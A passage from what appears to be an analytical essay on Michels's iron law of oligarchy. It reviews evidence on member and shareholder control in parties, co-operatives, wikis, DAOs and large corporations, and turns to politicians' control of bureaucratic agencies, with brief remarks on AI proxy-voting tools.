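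Karl Loxbo tested whether democracy within parties has declined by studying the Swedish Social Democrats, first in Swedish and then in an English article of 2013. In *Har den interna demokratin i politiska partier försämrats över tid?* ("Has intra-party democracy deteriorated over time?"), he argues that the belief in a decline rests on insufficient evidence. He chose the Social Democrats as a critical case because a decline ought to be easier to find there than anywhere else. He compared how the party decided on two major pension reforms, one in the 1950s and one in the 1990s, and found no decline. The leaders had been at least as independent of their activists in the 1950s, the supposed golden age, as they were in the 1990s.

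This is a problem for anyone who measures today's loss of influence against the mass party of the 1950s. It is also a problem for a simple reading of Michels, under which a party forty years older should have drifted further into oligarchy. But two decisions are a small sample, and activists may have been unusually well organized on pensions in one period or the other. The comparison also measures only change, so members could have had little control in both decades or a fair amount in both. And activists are only part of the membership, so a leader who overrules them may be siding with inactive members.

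Nicholas Aylott examined the same party's ties with the blue-collar unions and found some support for the theory that leaders had grown stronger, but the changes were patchy at the local level. He adds that some of the data behind the theory may understate the influence the unions kept. National rules and leaders are much easier to study than branches, so researchers may be overestimating how far power has moved to the top.

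Members' formal control of parties seems to have grown. Kölln and Polk (2015), in *Is Everyone Enjoying the Party?*, write that party members across European democracies have increasing influence over policy platforms and the choice of candidates or leaders. They also argue that parties benefit most from internal democracy when members' views resemble one another's and those of the party elite. But Dahl's test excludes votes on which members and leaders agree, so a ballot held when their views are alike is not evidence of member control.

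Leaders can also influence a ballot before it takes place. *Shifting perceptions of intra-party democracy*, a study of how the Swedish Liberal Party chose a leader in 2019, describes how a "steering agent" usually filters the candidates in Swedish parties. The agent does this on behalf of the party's main centres of power, partly out of public view, before the party formally decides. A count of the formal votes alone would miss most of the selection. Yet the Liberals' contest was unusually bitter and ended in a result that few had expected, so the filter does not always work. A fair test of members' new voting rights would therefore record who was kept off the ballot and how often the leadership's favourite lost.

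### Co-operatives and mutuals

Pessimists claim that worker co-operatives degenerate, meaning that they either fail as businesses or survive by becoming like other companies, with managers in charge and a growing number of employees who are not owners. This claim resembles Michels's law, but it combines two changes that can occur separately. Owners can lose control of their managers, and they can become a minority of the workforce.

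Joyce Rothschild-Whitt studied co-operatives and other collectives that had resisted the first change. In Tolbert and Hiatt's account of her 1979 article, the collectives that lasted refused to delegate authority, the step from which Michels derived everything else. All members had to agree on each key decision. They kept formal rules and specialized jobs to a minimum, chose new members who shared their values, and rotated work so that nobody became the only person who understood the accounts. Differences in reward were small, as in the ITU.

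Tolbert and Hiatt doubt that more than a very small set of organizations can do without delegation. To explain why, they quote the sociologist James Coleman, who co-wrote *Union Democracy*. An organization that can act only when every member agrees gives each member a veto, and it "can do nothing" whenever somebody objects. If each member independently accepts a proposal 99 times in 100, a group of ten will approve about 90 per cent of proposals unanimously, a group of a hundred about 37 per cent, and a group of a thousand almost none.

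Many American protest movements of the 1960s and early 1970s deliberately avoided hierarchy to keep their members in control, and some then found they had trouble acting at all. Tolbert and Hiatt also cite work by the sociologist Elisabeth Clemens which suggests that participatory groups need not be ineffective. The collectives show that members can keep control of a small organization when they agree on a great deal, which does not contradict Michels's thesis about large ones.

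A larger organization could adopt two practices from Rothschild-Whitt's collectives, job rotation and narrow pay differences, because neither depends on unanimity. The ITU also had small pay gaps, which is mildly encouraging because a printers' union and an alternative collective have little else in common. But she was describing organizations that had endured. Other collectives with rotating jobs and equal pay may have collapsed or been taken over by a few insiders, and her study would not include them.

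Mondragon, a large federation of worker co-operatives in the Basque Country, is a better test of size. The worker-members of each co-operative elect a governing council, which appoints the managers, so members have a formal say that few employees elsewhere have. The group has also acquired foreign subsidiaries whose employees are generally not members, one of the changes that the degeneration thesis predicts. But members may themselves prefer to share their profits and votes with fewer people, so becoming more like an ordinary company in this way does not show that managers have taken control from them. Mondragon's elections are evidence that members can keep formal control of a large co-operative. To show that members also have control in practice, researchers would need to examine cases in which members and managers disagreed.

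Nationwide, a British building society, is owned by its savers and mortgage borrowers, who elect its directors. In 2024 it bought the bank Virgin Money without holding a members' vote on the purchase. Virgin Money's shareholders did vote on whether to sell, so they had a more direct say in the deal than Nationwide's members. Whether this was oligarchy depends on what the members wanted. If most of them favoured the purchase, the board did as they wished without asking. If most opposed it, their only formal remedy was to vote against directors after the purchase was complete. The case clearly shows a gap in members' formal control over this decision, but it is only weak evidence about anything else.

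### Oligarchy in 683 wikis

The broadest test of Michels comes from websites that volunteers write together. Enthusiasts expected these projects to be unusually democratic, and they had some reason to, because a wiki can easily add any number of administrators, the users with special powers to delete pages and block people. *Laboratories of Oligarchy?* (Shaw and Hill, 2014) examined wikis hosted by a company called Wikia, mostly about subjects such as games and television series. The study started with 76,473 wikis, kept the 1 per cent with the most contributors and removed those with corrupted data, which left 683. The typical wiki among these had 218 contributors and seven administrators.

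Shaw and Hill tracked each wiki week by week up to April 2010, which gave them 146,858 weekly observations. They tested two parts of Michels's thesis. The first is that a few people monopolize authority. They measured this by how often a wiki appointed a new administrator and how much of the editing on its policy pages administrators did. The second is that leaders develop different goals from those of members. They measured this by how often administrators reverted, or completely undid, the edits of experienced contributors. They left out newcomers' edits because many reverts only remove spam and vandalism.

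As the number of registered contributors rose, all three measures moved in the direction Michels predicted. The table gives the coefficients from the full article and the differences they imply between two otherwise identical wikis, one with ten times as many registered contributors as the other.

| Measure, per week | Coefficient | Implied difference |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of appointing a new administrator | −0.210 | about 38% lower |
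| Administrators' edits to policy pages | 0.025 | about 6% more |
| Experienced contributors' edits reverted by administrators | 0.045 | about 11% more |

The article's text greatly overstates the last two effects. Shaw and Hill write that a 1 per cent increase in contributors is associated with 3 per cent more policy edits by administrators and 5 per cent more reverts, and their short conference version repeats the figures. But both sides of these equations are in logarithms, so the coefficients mean increases of 0.025 and 0.045 per cent. If the 3 per cent figure were right, doubling the contributors would multiply administrators' policy edits nearly eightfold, whereas the article's chart is almost flat over much of its range. Shaw and Hill concede that the typical effect is a fraction of an edit per week, and that members might not notice it as a shift into oligarchy.

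In the robustness checks, with ten times as many contributors, the administrators' share of policy edits rises by about five percentage points, and the share of experienced contributors' edits that administrators revert rises by about 0.2 points. Administrators therefore write a noticeably larger share of the rules, but overrule established contributors only very slightly more often.

The fall in appointments is larger, but the estimate holds the wiki's weekly activity constant, and a growing wiki usually gets busier. More weekly edits go with a much higher chance of a new administrator. If a wiki's registered contributors, pages, weekly editors and weekly edits all double, the coefficients imply that the odds of an appointment rise by about 10 per cent. Administrators still become scarcer relative to contributors, because twice as many people compete for roughly the same number of posts.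 The finding therefore supports Michels, although the leadership still admits new people as the wiki grows, but too slowly to keep pace with the number of contributors.

Slow growth in the number of leaders does not necessarily mean that existing leaders are keeping others out. *Fueling Volunteer Growth* (2026), a study of Wikipedia's administrators, found no mass exodus but a decline concentrated on large language editions, and treats the decline as a shortage of people to do the work. A count of appointments cannot distinguish administrators who can't find successors from those who refuse to have any. Seattle Wiki, Shaw and Hill's example, had added no administrators since late 2005 although contributors kept arriving, and only its discussion pages could show whether anyone had asked to become one.

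The revert measure is the closest thing in this literature to Dahl's count of who prevails in open disagreements, since each revert records an administrator overruling a contributor. But it includes only the administrators' wins. A full count would also include the cases in which a contributor reverted an administrator and the revert stood. Researchers would also need to know what most contributors wanted, because an administrator who undoes one person's edit may be enforcing the majority's view.

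Despite these faults, Shaw and Hill avoided the selection problem in studies of famous exceptions by taking every usable wiki above a size threshold, whether or not it looked oligarchic. They got similar results when they narrowed the sample to the largest 300 and the largest 100. They say they tested only the direction of change, because Michels never specified how much concentration amounts to oligarchy. They also mention that some wikis looked robustly democratic, and call these exceptional. The study is therefore decent evidence of a tendency toward oligarchy and further evidence against an iron law, but it can't establish what proportion of wikis are oligarchies.

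### Founders, administrators and token holders

Many online communities begin with a founder in charge, unlike the organization of equals that Michels started from. For *The Relational Origins of Rules in Online Communities*, Kiene, Hwang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 40 leaders of Reddit forums, wikis, and servers in the Fediverse, a network of independently run social media sites. A Reddit forum's founder and the moderators he appoints do most of the governing. The person who creates a wiki becomes its leader in practice. Founders of Fediverse servers govern alone, and control who may join and which other servers their users can reach. Kiene and colleagues found that changes to the rules depended partly on how much work volunteer leaders could manage, and on whether members had a way to give feedback. Because they interviewed only leaders, their study cannot show how often members asked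 for a change and failed to get one.

Members of communities like these have no original control to lose, though they may gain some if the founder tires of the job or decides to share it. *Trust and Friction* (2025), a study of decentralized social media, found that people generally trusted their administrators to act in good faith but knew it was risky to trust someone they might never have met. Many of them are probably lucky in Barry's sense, and would learn how much control they had only if they fell out with their administrator.

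When members vote, the result can exaggerate how much they have scrutinized a candidate. Wikipedia's editors choose administrators in a public discussion, voting one after another and seeing how others have voted. *Endorsement Without New Evidence* (2026) examines whether a bigger margin in these contests reflects more independent scrutiny or more people deferring to earlier voters. According to its subtitle, sequential voting inflates mandates. If the first twenty voters looked into a candidate's record and the next hundred followed them, the result would look like the judgement of 120 people but rest on the research of twenty. The members would still have chosen the administrator, but anyone who persuaded the early voters would have had a large advantage.

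Decentralized autonomous organizations, or DAOs, were supposed to use software to solve the problem of leaders. A DAO's rules are a program on a blockchain, and people who hold its tokens vote on changes. Pahari (2026), in *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, identifies three common mechanisms that concentrate voting power: registering tokens, staking them (locking them up for a time), and delegating votes to somebody else. Designers had introduced these mechanisms to improve security or participation. Registration and staking take effort that large holders can more easily justify, so dilution of small holders' votes probably explains part of the concentration. Delegation helps people who don't have time to vote, but it also gives a few delegates control of many votes.

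*Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025) cites an analysis of Uniswap, a large cryptocurrency exchange governed in this way, in which people and firms with very few tokens of their own attracted a disproportionate share of delegated votes, as did those connected with major venture capital firms. Delegates whose earlier proposals had succeeded also tended to receive more votes. This is close to the pattern Michels described, in which success in office brings the means to succeed again. Unlike in the parties he studied, however, votes in DAOs usually go with tokens, so a rich holder can dominate the others without being a leader. Concentrated votes are therefore not enough to show that leaders control a DAO, because some members may have captured it from the rest.

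Formal votes may also leave out most of the important decisions. *Agentic Analysis for Agentic Infrastructure* (2026) examined the public process behind ERC-8004, a proposed technical standard on the Ethereum blockchain. Anyone could take part, but a few participants with the time and reputation to stay involved settled routine questions without a vote, such as whether a proposal was ready or an objection was substantive.

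### What exceptions can and cannot establish

Scholars wrote about the ITU because it was exceptional, which limits how much can be inferred from it about other unions. In a hypothetical population of 1,000 unions, members control 30. Researchers write books about ten of the 30, because they are interesting, and about ten of the other 970. Half the books then describe a union under member control, although only 3 per cent of unions are. Readers who treated the books as a representative sample would overestimate the share of member-controlled unions by a factor of more than sixteen.

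Selection can also favor oligarchic cases. Michels chose the party that had disappointed him, and a union draws more attention when prosecutors pursue its leaders than when it holds an honest, uneventful election. Loxbo said he chose his case because a decline was most likely there, so finding none is more informative than it would be in a randomly chosen party, provided he was right about where to look. The 683 wikis are the least selected group, but only wikis with many contributors were included. If entrenched administrators drive people away, some of the most oligarchic wikis would have stayed too small for the sample.

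These tests refute the iron law as a universal rule, since one exception is enough, even if researchers went looking for it. Members of the ITU kept replacing their leaders, and members of the UAW removed a caucus from power after seventy years. There is still reasonable support for a tendency toward oligarchy. It appears in the wikis, which were not hand-picked cases, although the effects are mostly small. Studies of DAOs and technical standards describe similar mechanisms in organizations whose founders had promised the opposite.

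The intermediate claim, that oligarchy is the usual outcome, may well be true of large unions, but none of these studies measures how many unions or parties are oligarchies. A single recovery is little help in estimating that share. Suppose the UAW's members had the same chance of regaining control every year and succeeded after seventy years. The best estimate of that chance is about 1.4 per cent a year, but anything from 0.04 to 5 per cent would be statistically compatible with it. If unions also lose member control at 5 per cent a year, the figure used earlier for illustration, the long-run share of oligarchies could be anywhere from about half to nearly all. That range is probably too low, because the UAW is in the calculation only because its members regained control.

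## Managers and shareholders in the large corporation

Researchers have tallied who controls large companies much more often than how many unions or parties are oligarchies. Most of this work goes back to *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), in which the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means argued that ownership had separated from control in the largest American companies. Managerialism, the thesis that salaried managers control large organizations, rests largely on their figures. Unlike members of a co-operative, shareholders usually vote in proportion to the shares they own, so one family can outvote a hundred thousand small investors within the rules.

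### Why small shareholders don't watch managers

Suppose an investor owns 0.01 per cent of a company worth $10 billion, a stake of $1 million. The managers plan an acquisition that would waste $100 million. She could stop it by investigating the deal and rallying other shareholders, at a cost to herself of $50,000. The shareholders together would gain 2,000 times what she spent, but her own part of the gain would be $10,000, so she would lose $40,000 by doing everybody a favour. In general, a shareholder profits from acting only if

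*s* × *p* × *G* > *c*,

where *s* is her fraction of the shares, *p* the chance that her effort succeeds, *G* the gain to the whole company and *c* her cost. If she is certain to succeed, she needs 0.05 per cent of the shares to break even. If she has one chance in ten, she needs 0.5 per cent, which would cost $50 million.

Demsetz and Lehn (1985) describe the same choice for an owner who doesn't oversee the managers. He keeps all the time and energy he saves but bears the harm to the company only in proportion to his shares. This is a worse problem than the dilution of votes in a large union, because the effort wouldn't be worth it to him even if it were sure to work. Still, an investor who spreads her money over a hundred companies to reduce risk may have knowingly accepted having little say in any of them.

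Means (1931) wrote in *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry* that a small shareholder can ignore the annual meeting, attend and cast a vote that hardly counts, or sign a proxy that lets a committee vote for her. The managers appoint the committee and the committee elects the board, so the managers can practically name their own successors. The closest parallel Means could find was the Catholic Church, where popes choose the cardinals who elect the next pope.

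His most extreme case was the Pennsylvania Railroad. At the end of 1929 its largest shareholder, an employees' savings association, held 0.34 per cent of the stock. The twenty largest holders together had 2.7 per cent, and no director had even 0.1 per cent.

### Counting the controllers

Berle and Means studied the 200 largest American companies outside finance as of the end of 1929. They defined control as the practical power to choose the board or most of it, and classified a company as management-controlled if no person or small group held enough shares to dominate it. By this definition, managers controlled 44 per cent of the companies and 58 per cent of their combined wealth. People used legal devices such as pyramids of holding companies to control another 21 per cent of the companies. The Van Sweringen brothers, for instance, controlled eight railroads with assets of over $2 billion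 with an investment of less than $20 million. Only 11 per cent of the companies had an owner or small group with at least half the stock.

In practice, Means used a stricter test for management control than the one later writers usually report, which is the absence of any shareholder with 20 per cent. He knew of no holding above 5 per cent in any company he put in this class. He usually treated companies with a largest holding between 5 and 20 per cent as jointly controlled, and counted each as half a company on each side.

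The evidence was much weaker than the definition. Means had reasonably reliable information on nearly two-thirds of the companies, classified some of the others on "street knowledge", and admitted that many of his percentages were based on careful guesses. Cheffins and Bank (2009), in *Is Berle and Means Really a Myth?*, re-examined the 88½ companies classed as management-controlled and found that only 21 had met the 20 per cent test directly. Berle and Means had presumed management control in the other 67½, about three-quarters of the class, either because they could not tell who was in charge or because the company's main shareholder was itself a management-controlled company.

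In 1940 the Temporary National Economic Committee (TNEC), set up by Congress and the president, published much better data, including the twenty largest holdings in each of the 200 largest companies. It found a centre of control in all but 61 of them. Time's *Thirteen Families*, drawing on the same research, reported that little more than 1 per cent of shareholders held most of the voting power in the average large company. But the economist R. A. Gordon drew the opposite conclusion from the data. In 33 of the companies where the TNEC had seen a dominant group, that group held less than 30 per cent and consisted of two or more families or companies. If three families own 9 per cent each, whether they control the company depends on whether they vote together, and a list of holdings cannot show that.

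The economist Robert Larner repeated the exercise for 1963 and found no controlling owner in 169 of the 200 largest companies, or 85 per cent. He called the managerial revolution "close to complete". He counted any shareholder with 10 per cent as a possible controller, a lower threshold than Berle and Means used, which should have led him to class fewer companies as management-controlled. About two-fifths of the increase in management control since 1929 came from a decline in control through legal devices, from 41 companies to eight, and a little over a third came from a decline in control by minority owners.

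Jean-Marie Chevalier and Philip Burch soon got very different results. Both studied companies as they were in 1965, and both found management control in only about 40 per cent. Edward Herman used data from 1974 and got a result close to Larner's. Their figures in the table come from Cheffins and Bank.

| Study | Companies | Year of data | Stake treated as enough for control | Share under management control |
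|---|---|---|---|---|
| Means | 200 largest outside finance | 1929 | roughly 20% | 44% |
| TNEC | 200 largest outside finance | 1938 | varied | 31% |
| Larner | 200 largest outside finance | 1963 | 10% | 85% |
| Chevalier | 200 largest manufacturers | 1965 | 5%, with a board seat | 40% |
| Burch | 300 large industrial companies | 1965 | 5%, with a board seat | 41% |
| Herman | 200 largest outside finance | 1974 | 5% | 83% |

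Cheffins and Bank suspect that the sceptical studies found so little management control because they used a 5 per cent threshold. That can't be the whole explanation, since Herman also used 5 per cent and found more than twice as much management control as Chevalier. The choice of companies probably mattered too. Chevalier looked only at manufacturers, and Means had already found that ownership and control had separated least among industrial companies and most among railroads and utilities. Burch relied heavily on the financial press, which can reveal family influence that official filings miss but can also exaggerate it.

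### From the company to the ruling class

James Burnham, an American political writer who had recently broken with Trotskyism, made a far bigger claim in *The Managerial Revolution* (1941). He predicted that managers, including engineers, production executives and the heads of government bureaus, would replace capitalists as the ruling class. The state would own the main industries, and the managers would rule through the state. He thought Soviet Russia, Nazi Germany and New Deal America were all moving towards this system at different speeds.

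George Orwell's 1946 essay *Second Thoughts on James Burnham* was a reply to Burnham. Orwell thought it plausible that the world was drifting towards oligarchy, but objected that Burnham kept predicting that whatever was happening would continue. In 1941, for example, Burnham had expected Germany to win the war. Orwell attributed this habit to a worship of power that makes whoever is winning look invincible. Berle and Means's figures concerned how company boards were chosen, so they could not have supported Burnham's prediction about how countries would be governed.

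After the war, many sociologists were more optimistic about the separation of ownership and control. Mizruchi (2004), in *Berle and Means revisited*, recounts how Daniel Bell and Ralf Dahrendorf saw it as the break-up of the old capitalist class, and so as a gain for democracy. Berle and Means had worried that managers would answer neither to shareholders nor to the public. A rich family's loss of control over a corporation does not by itself give small shareholders any control.

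### Michels in the boardroom

Tolbert and Hiatt find close parallels between Berle and Means's argument and Michels's. Shareholders ratify a slate of candidates picked by the board, much as party members approved the delegates local leaders proposed. Managers decide what shareholders learn about the company and can issue misleading accounts, as party leaders could through the press they controlled. Corporate and party leaders also acquire interests of their own. A manager might shift profits into a subsidiary in which he has a larger stake, or use inside information to buy shares from present shareholders at a low price and sell them to future ones at a high price.

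Michels attributed leaders' control mainly to their indispensability, whereas Berle and Means attributed managers' control mainly to the scattering of shares. If Berle and Means are right, a single large shareholder should be able to restore shareholder control. Michels's argument implies that even this shareholder will depend on managers who know the business better than he does.

A fight at the Standard Oil Company of Indiana in 1929 gives some support to both. John D. Rockefeller Jr. had dominated the company for years with 14.5 per cent of the stock, but its chairman, Colonel Robert Stewart, refused to resign when Rockefeller asked him to. Stewart controlled the company's proxy machinery and had the board's support. He appealed to the 16,000 employees who owned shares, and during the contest the company declared a 50 per cent stock dividend. Rockefeller had to hire lawyers and write to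 the shareholders at his own considerable expense. He won 65 per cent of the votes cast.

This is the kind of open disagreement that Dahl's test requires, and the leader lost. If Rockefeller voted all his shares, Means's vote totals imply that he also won about 59 per cent of the other votes cast. So the owners of most of the other stock voted sided with him, but they got a choice only because one of the richest men in America paid for the campaign. Means doubted that a less prestigious man with the same stake could have done it.

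Tolbert and Hiatt note that Berle and Means had very little evidence that managers' interests diverged from those of shareholders, beyond a list of railroads ruined by financial mismanagement. Economists later looked for such evidence by comparing the profits of owner-controlled and manager-controlled companies. Mizruchi reports that the most comprehensive of these studies, by Larner, found only negligible differences. David James and Michael Soref found in 1981 that falling profits were the best predictor of a chief executive's dismissal, whether or not the company had a controlling owner.

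These results count against the idea that managers can ignore profit, but they don't show that shareholders are in control. Competition might force managers to make money even if no shareholder ever voted, and shareholders would then benefit without directing anyone. The dismissals are somewhat better evidence of control because somebody removed a leader, though it was usually the board rather than the shareholders.

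### Hidden families and visible ones

Maurice Zeitlin, an American sociologist, attacked the whole thesis in 1974 and suggested that the separation of ownership and control was a "pseudofact". According to Mizruchi, he pointed out that nearly half of the companies Berle and Means classed as management-controlled had no identified centre of control, which left at most 23 per cent of the 200 clearly under their managers. He used an article in *Fortune* and Larner's data to argue that at least 40 per cent of Larner's companies had controlling owners. With Burch's findings, the figure might reach 60 per cent or more. Zeitlin believed that families could hide their power by spreading their shares among relatives, trusts and other companies. In later work on Chile, he and Richard Ratcliff traced kinship ties and found control that the usual thresholds missed.

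An investigator with access to the records can check Zeitlin's theory, unlike the theories of hidden rulers that Dahl complained about. Congressional investigators had done so for the Pennsylvania Railroad, tracing shares held through brokers and nominees to their real owners. This lowered the figure for the top twenty shareholders' holdings from 3.6 to 2.7 per cent, because the brokers' accounts had mostly combined the shares of many clients. The result may not hold for other companies, but it shows that anonymous holdings may conceal dispersion as well as concentration.

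Outside the United States, large companies often have an identifiable controlling owner. Rafael La Porta, Florencio Lopez-de-Silanes and Andrei Shleifer, in *Corporate Ownership Around the World* (1999), traced the ultimate owners of the 20 largest listed companies in each of 27 rich economies. When they set the threshold for control at 20 per cent of the votes, 36 per cent of the companies had no controlling owner, families controlled 30 per cent and states controlled 18 per cent. None of the 20 British companies had a controlling owner, while all 20 Mexican companies did. In the United States, 16 of the 20 had no shareholder with even 10 per cent of the votes.

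Clifford Holderness argued in *The Myth of Diffuse Ownership in the United States* (2009) that America was not so different. In a random sample of 375 listed companies, 96 per cent had at least one shareholder with 5 per cent or more, and the largest shareholder in those companies owned 26 per cent on average. Cheffins and Bank object that other researchers found far fewer large shareholders, and that Holderness sampled companies of all sizes, while Berle and Means wrote about very large ones. In a survey of 4,202 American companies in 1995, directors and officers owned an average of 21 per cent of the stock, but only 1.5 per cent in the largest 420.

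Holderness could therefore be right about most companies, while Berle and Means could be right about the companies that account for most of the market's value. Companies in the S&P 500 index made up little more than a tenth of the companies on the main American exchanges, but about three-quarters of their value. In 2004, 79 per cent of the S&P 500 companies had no founder, insider group, government or other company with a stake above 10 per cent.

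None of this raises the baseline for ordinary shareholders. Where a family owns 30 per cent of a company and appoints its managers, managerialism does not describe that company, but the owners of the other 70 per cent may still have no say. Means thought that a majority owner left the minority with almost no control. The other shareholders have lost control to a fellow member, whether the controlling family protects everyone's investment by watching the managers closely or takes more than its share.

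### Takeovers and contested elections

Shareholders might also control managers through the threat of a takeover. If bad management depresses the share price, an outsider can buy the company cheaply, replace the managers and profit from the recovery. But the threat still leaves managers a good deal of room. If a bidder has to offer 30 per cent more than the market price, the bid is worthwhile only when better managers would make the company worth at least 1.3 times its current price. The present managers can therefore run it at up to about 23 per cent below its potential value without attracting a bid. Mizruchi adds that a takeover usually comes only after shareholders have borne a fall in the value of their shares.

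Managers have also found ways to weaken the threat of a takeover. According to Tolbert and Hiatt, most large American companies had adopted "poison pills" by the 1990s, which are arrangements for issuing stock that make a company much more expensive to acquire. Golden parachutes, the large payments that managers receive if they lose their jobs, discourage them from fighting a bid but also soften the punishment for running the company badly. Managers can sometimes choose who takes control from them, too. In 1930 the managers of Youngstown Sheet & Tube, facing a new group of shareholders led by Cyrus Eaton, tried to merge with Bethlehem Steel instead. Means thought most of them would have kept their posts under Bethlehem, though not their control.

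The remaining formal remedy is to vote the directors out, but shareholders rarely get the chance. *The Myth of the Shareholder Franchise* (2007), by the legal scholar Lucian Bebchuk, found that between 1996 and 2005 rival teams seeking to run an American company differently, rather than to buy it, contested only about a dozen board elections a year. Only about two of those were at companies worth more than $200 million. In nearly all other elections, the board's candidates ran unopposed.

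Shareholders may have been dissatisfied even though contests were rare. The cost of a contest discourages dissatisfied shareholders, as in the example of the 0.01 per cent holder, while the existing board can charge its own campaign to the company. American rules have become more favourable to challengers since Bebchuk wrote. Since 2022 both sides in a contested election have had to list each other's candidates on their voting cards, so shareholders voting by proxy can choose individuals from either slate.

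### Fund managers and AI

Most of the evidence above concerns people and families who owned shares directly, but institutions have since taken over much of that ownership. According to Cheffins and Bank, mutual funds, pension funds and insurers held 18 per cent of American corporate stock in 1970 and 47 per cent in 2008. Bebchuk and Scott Hirst's *The Specter of the Giant Three* (2019) estimates that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together cast about a quarter of the votes at S&P 500 companies. All three are best known for index funds, which buy shares in every company on a list and hold them for as long as the company stays on it.

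A fund manager with 8 per cent of the votes can get a chief executive's attention but has little to gain from it. In the earlier example, stopping the $100 million acquisition would make an 8 per cent stake worth $8 million more, but that gain would go to the fund's investors. A manager charging them 0.05 per cent a year would earn an extra $4,000 a year, against a cost of $50,000. A rival index fund that had done nothing would see its shares in the company rise just as much. Index funds have therefore gathered scattered votes but given the managers who cast them little reason to monitor companies.

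In the 1960s and 1970s, the trust departments of American banks held large blocks of shares for their clients, and some critics concluded that these concentrated votes gave banks control of much of industry. Cheffins and Bank reply that the banks generally sided with managers and sold the shares when they were unhappy. An index fund can't sell a company's shares merely because the company is badly run, so its vote matters more.

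Fund managers do sometimes vote against a board. In 2021 Engine No. 1, a small investment firm with about 0.02 per cent of ExxonMobil, only twice the stake of the investor in the example, won three seats on the company's board with the help of votes from the large index-fund managers. A few institutions held enough votes to change the result, so the firm didn't need to persuade hundreds of thousands of individuals.

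The people whose money is in these funds had no direct part in that decision. In 2022 BlackRock began to let some institutional clients direct votes on the shares it held for them, and Vanguard and State Street have since introduced their own programmes. Clients typically choose a general voting policy from a list rather than deciding each question themselves. This gives them some of the fund manager's influence, but each is again a small holder with little reason to study the companies. If clients vote differently from one another, company managers may find it easier to prevail than when they faced a single large bloc.

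AI has entered this chain at the point where institutions decide how to vote. The Wall Street Journal reported in January 2026 that JPMorgan's asset-management arm was dropping outside proxy advisers, the firms that recommend how to vote at thousands of annual meetings. For American companies, it would instead use an internal AI system, Proxy IQ, to analyse the meetings and make recommendations to portfolio managers. On that account, the system takes over the advisers' work. Investors in JPMorgan's funds had already delegated their votes, but they could still lose influence if portfolio managers approve recommendations the managers would once have questioned. To detect such a loss, researchers would have to compare votes before and after the change on questions where the investors' wishes were known.

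AI could also make shareholders stronger. If it cut the cost of investigating and opposing the $100 million acquisition from $50,000 to $5,000, the owner of 0.01 per cent of the shares would gain $5,000 by acting rather than lose $40,000. She would still have to win over the other shareholders, and the managers would have the same tools, so cheaper analysis doesn't guarantee her more control.

### The baseline for shareholders

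At the largest American companies, the baseline for influence is low for small shareholders but above zero for shareholders as a group. In most years, shareholders approve the board's candidates because nobody else is running. Occasionally a wealthy owner, a bidder or an activist fund organizes them, and then they can remove directors, as they did at Standard Oil of Indiana and ExxonMobil. No study cited here measures how often shareholders prevail when they disagree with managers, so the evidence doesn't support stating the baseline as a single percentage.

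The baseline for shareholder influence depends heavily on the date. Cheffins and Bank report that 14 of Britain's 15 largest industrial companies still had a large shareholder in 1912, whereas La Porta and his colleagues found no controlling owner in any of the 20 largest British companies of the mid-1990s. In the United States, shareholders in 1963 were mostly dispersed individuals. By 2021 they included fund managers who could join forces against a board, and whose baseline influence was considerably higher.

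In countries where families or the state control most large companies, researchers need separate baselines for the controlling owner and for everyone else. A Mexican family that appoints its company's managers could lose a great deal of control by handing decisions to AI. The company's small shareholders have much less to lose, because the family can already outvote them.

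## Public agencies and the politicians who direct them

Citizens have less direct control over a public agency than shareholders have over a company, because they don't vote for the people at the top of it. They elect politicians, who write the agency's laws, set its budget and choose its head. The head then directs the staff. Control can weaken at each step. A voter who picks one of two candidates is choosing on taxes, schools and defence at once, so the winner learns little about what voters think of a specific issue such as grazing fees. Politicians often disagree with one another about what an agency should do, and may not know what it is doing. The head depends on subordinates, down to the front-line officials who decide individual cases. Governments have begun to hand those officials' discretion to software.

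Suppose politicians want what most citizens want on 80 per cent of yes-or-no questions, and an agency does what the politicians want 80 per cent of the time, whichever side they are on. The agency then does what most citizens want 68 per cent of the time: 64 per cent because the politicians agree with most citizens and the agency obeys, and 4 per cent because the politicians disagree with most citizens and the agency disobeys. Perfect obedience would raise the figure to only 80 per cent, since the agency would also follow the politicians when they departed from majority opinion. An agency that ignored politicians but happened to share the majority's view on 90 per cent of questions would serve citizens better still, but the citizens would only be lucky in Barry's sense, getting what they wanted without having influenced the agency.

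Max Weber thought the link between politicians and officials was especially weak. In *Economy and Society* (1922), he wrote that a political master faces trained officials as an amateur faces experts, whether the master is a monarch, a parliament or a whole people voting in referendums. Frederick the Great of Prussia ordered the abolition of serfdom, but his officials ignored the orders because they saw them as an amateur's passing ideas. Weber added that officials protect their advantage by keeping what they know secret.

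Weber did not conclude that officials always win. He argued that if being indispensable were enough to give people power, slaves would have ruled the societies that depended on their labour. This argument counts against Michels, who made the leaders' indispensability the main cause of oligarchy. In a 1918 pamphlet, Weber proposed giving Germany's parliament a proper right of inquiry, so that its members could question officials and learn the business of government. Politicians who lack expertise can also hire other experts to check the officials, as legislatures do when they employ their own researchers and auditors.

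### Autonomy and discretion

Bureaucratic autonomy is a public agency's ability to follow its own preferences against those of the elected politicians who are supposed to direct it. In *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy*, Carpenter (2001) describes officials acting on their own wishes while politicians and organized interests who would prefer something else defer to them.

Discretion is the leeway that politicians deliberately give an agency. A legislature gives discretion when it bans "unsafe" food additives and lets an agency's chemists decide which ones to list. If the chemists then ban an additive that most legislators want to keep, and the legislators dare not reverse the ban because the public trusts the chemists more than it trusts them, the agency has autonomy. Its reputation, which the legislature did not grant, now protects its power to draw up the list.

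Many political scientists use "autonomy" and "discretion" interchangeably. Bersch and Fukuyama (2023), in *Defining Bureaucratic Autonomy*, treat autonomy as the degree of discretion that politicians should grant. Caughey, Chatfield and Cohon, in *Defining, Mapping, and Measuring Bureaucratic Autonomy*, object that such definitions overlook what an agency does before anyone grants it discretion, such as lobbying for the law it will later apply. They define an autonomous agency as one that forms its goals independently and can act on them without others vetoing, reversing or punishing its actions. By this definition, an agency that is free of the legislature's control but takes orders from an industry is not very autonomous.

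Caughey and colleagues also reject Carpenter's condition that an agency is autonomous only if it and the politicians disagree. Under that condition, an agency would lose its autonomy by persuading politicians to agree with it. They are probably right about the concept, but they accept that autonomy, like control in Dahl's test, may be impossible to observe without a conflict.

### Reputations and coalitions

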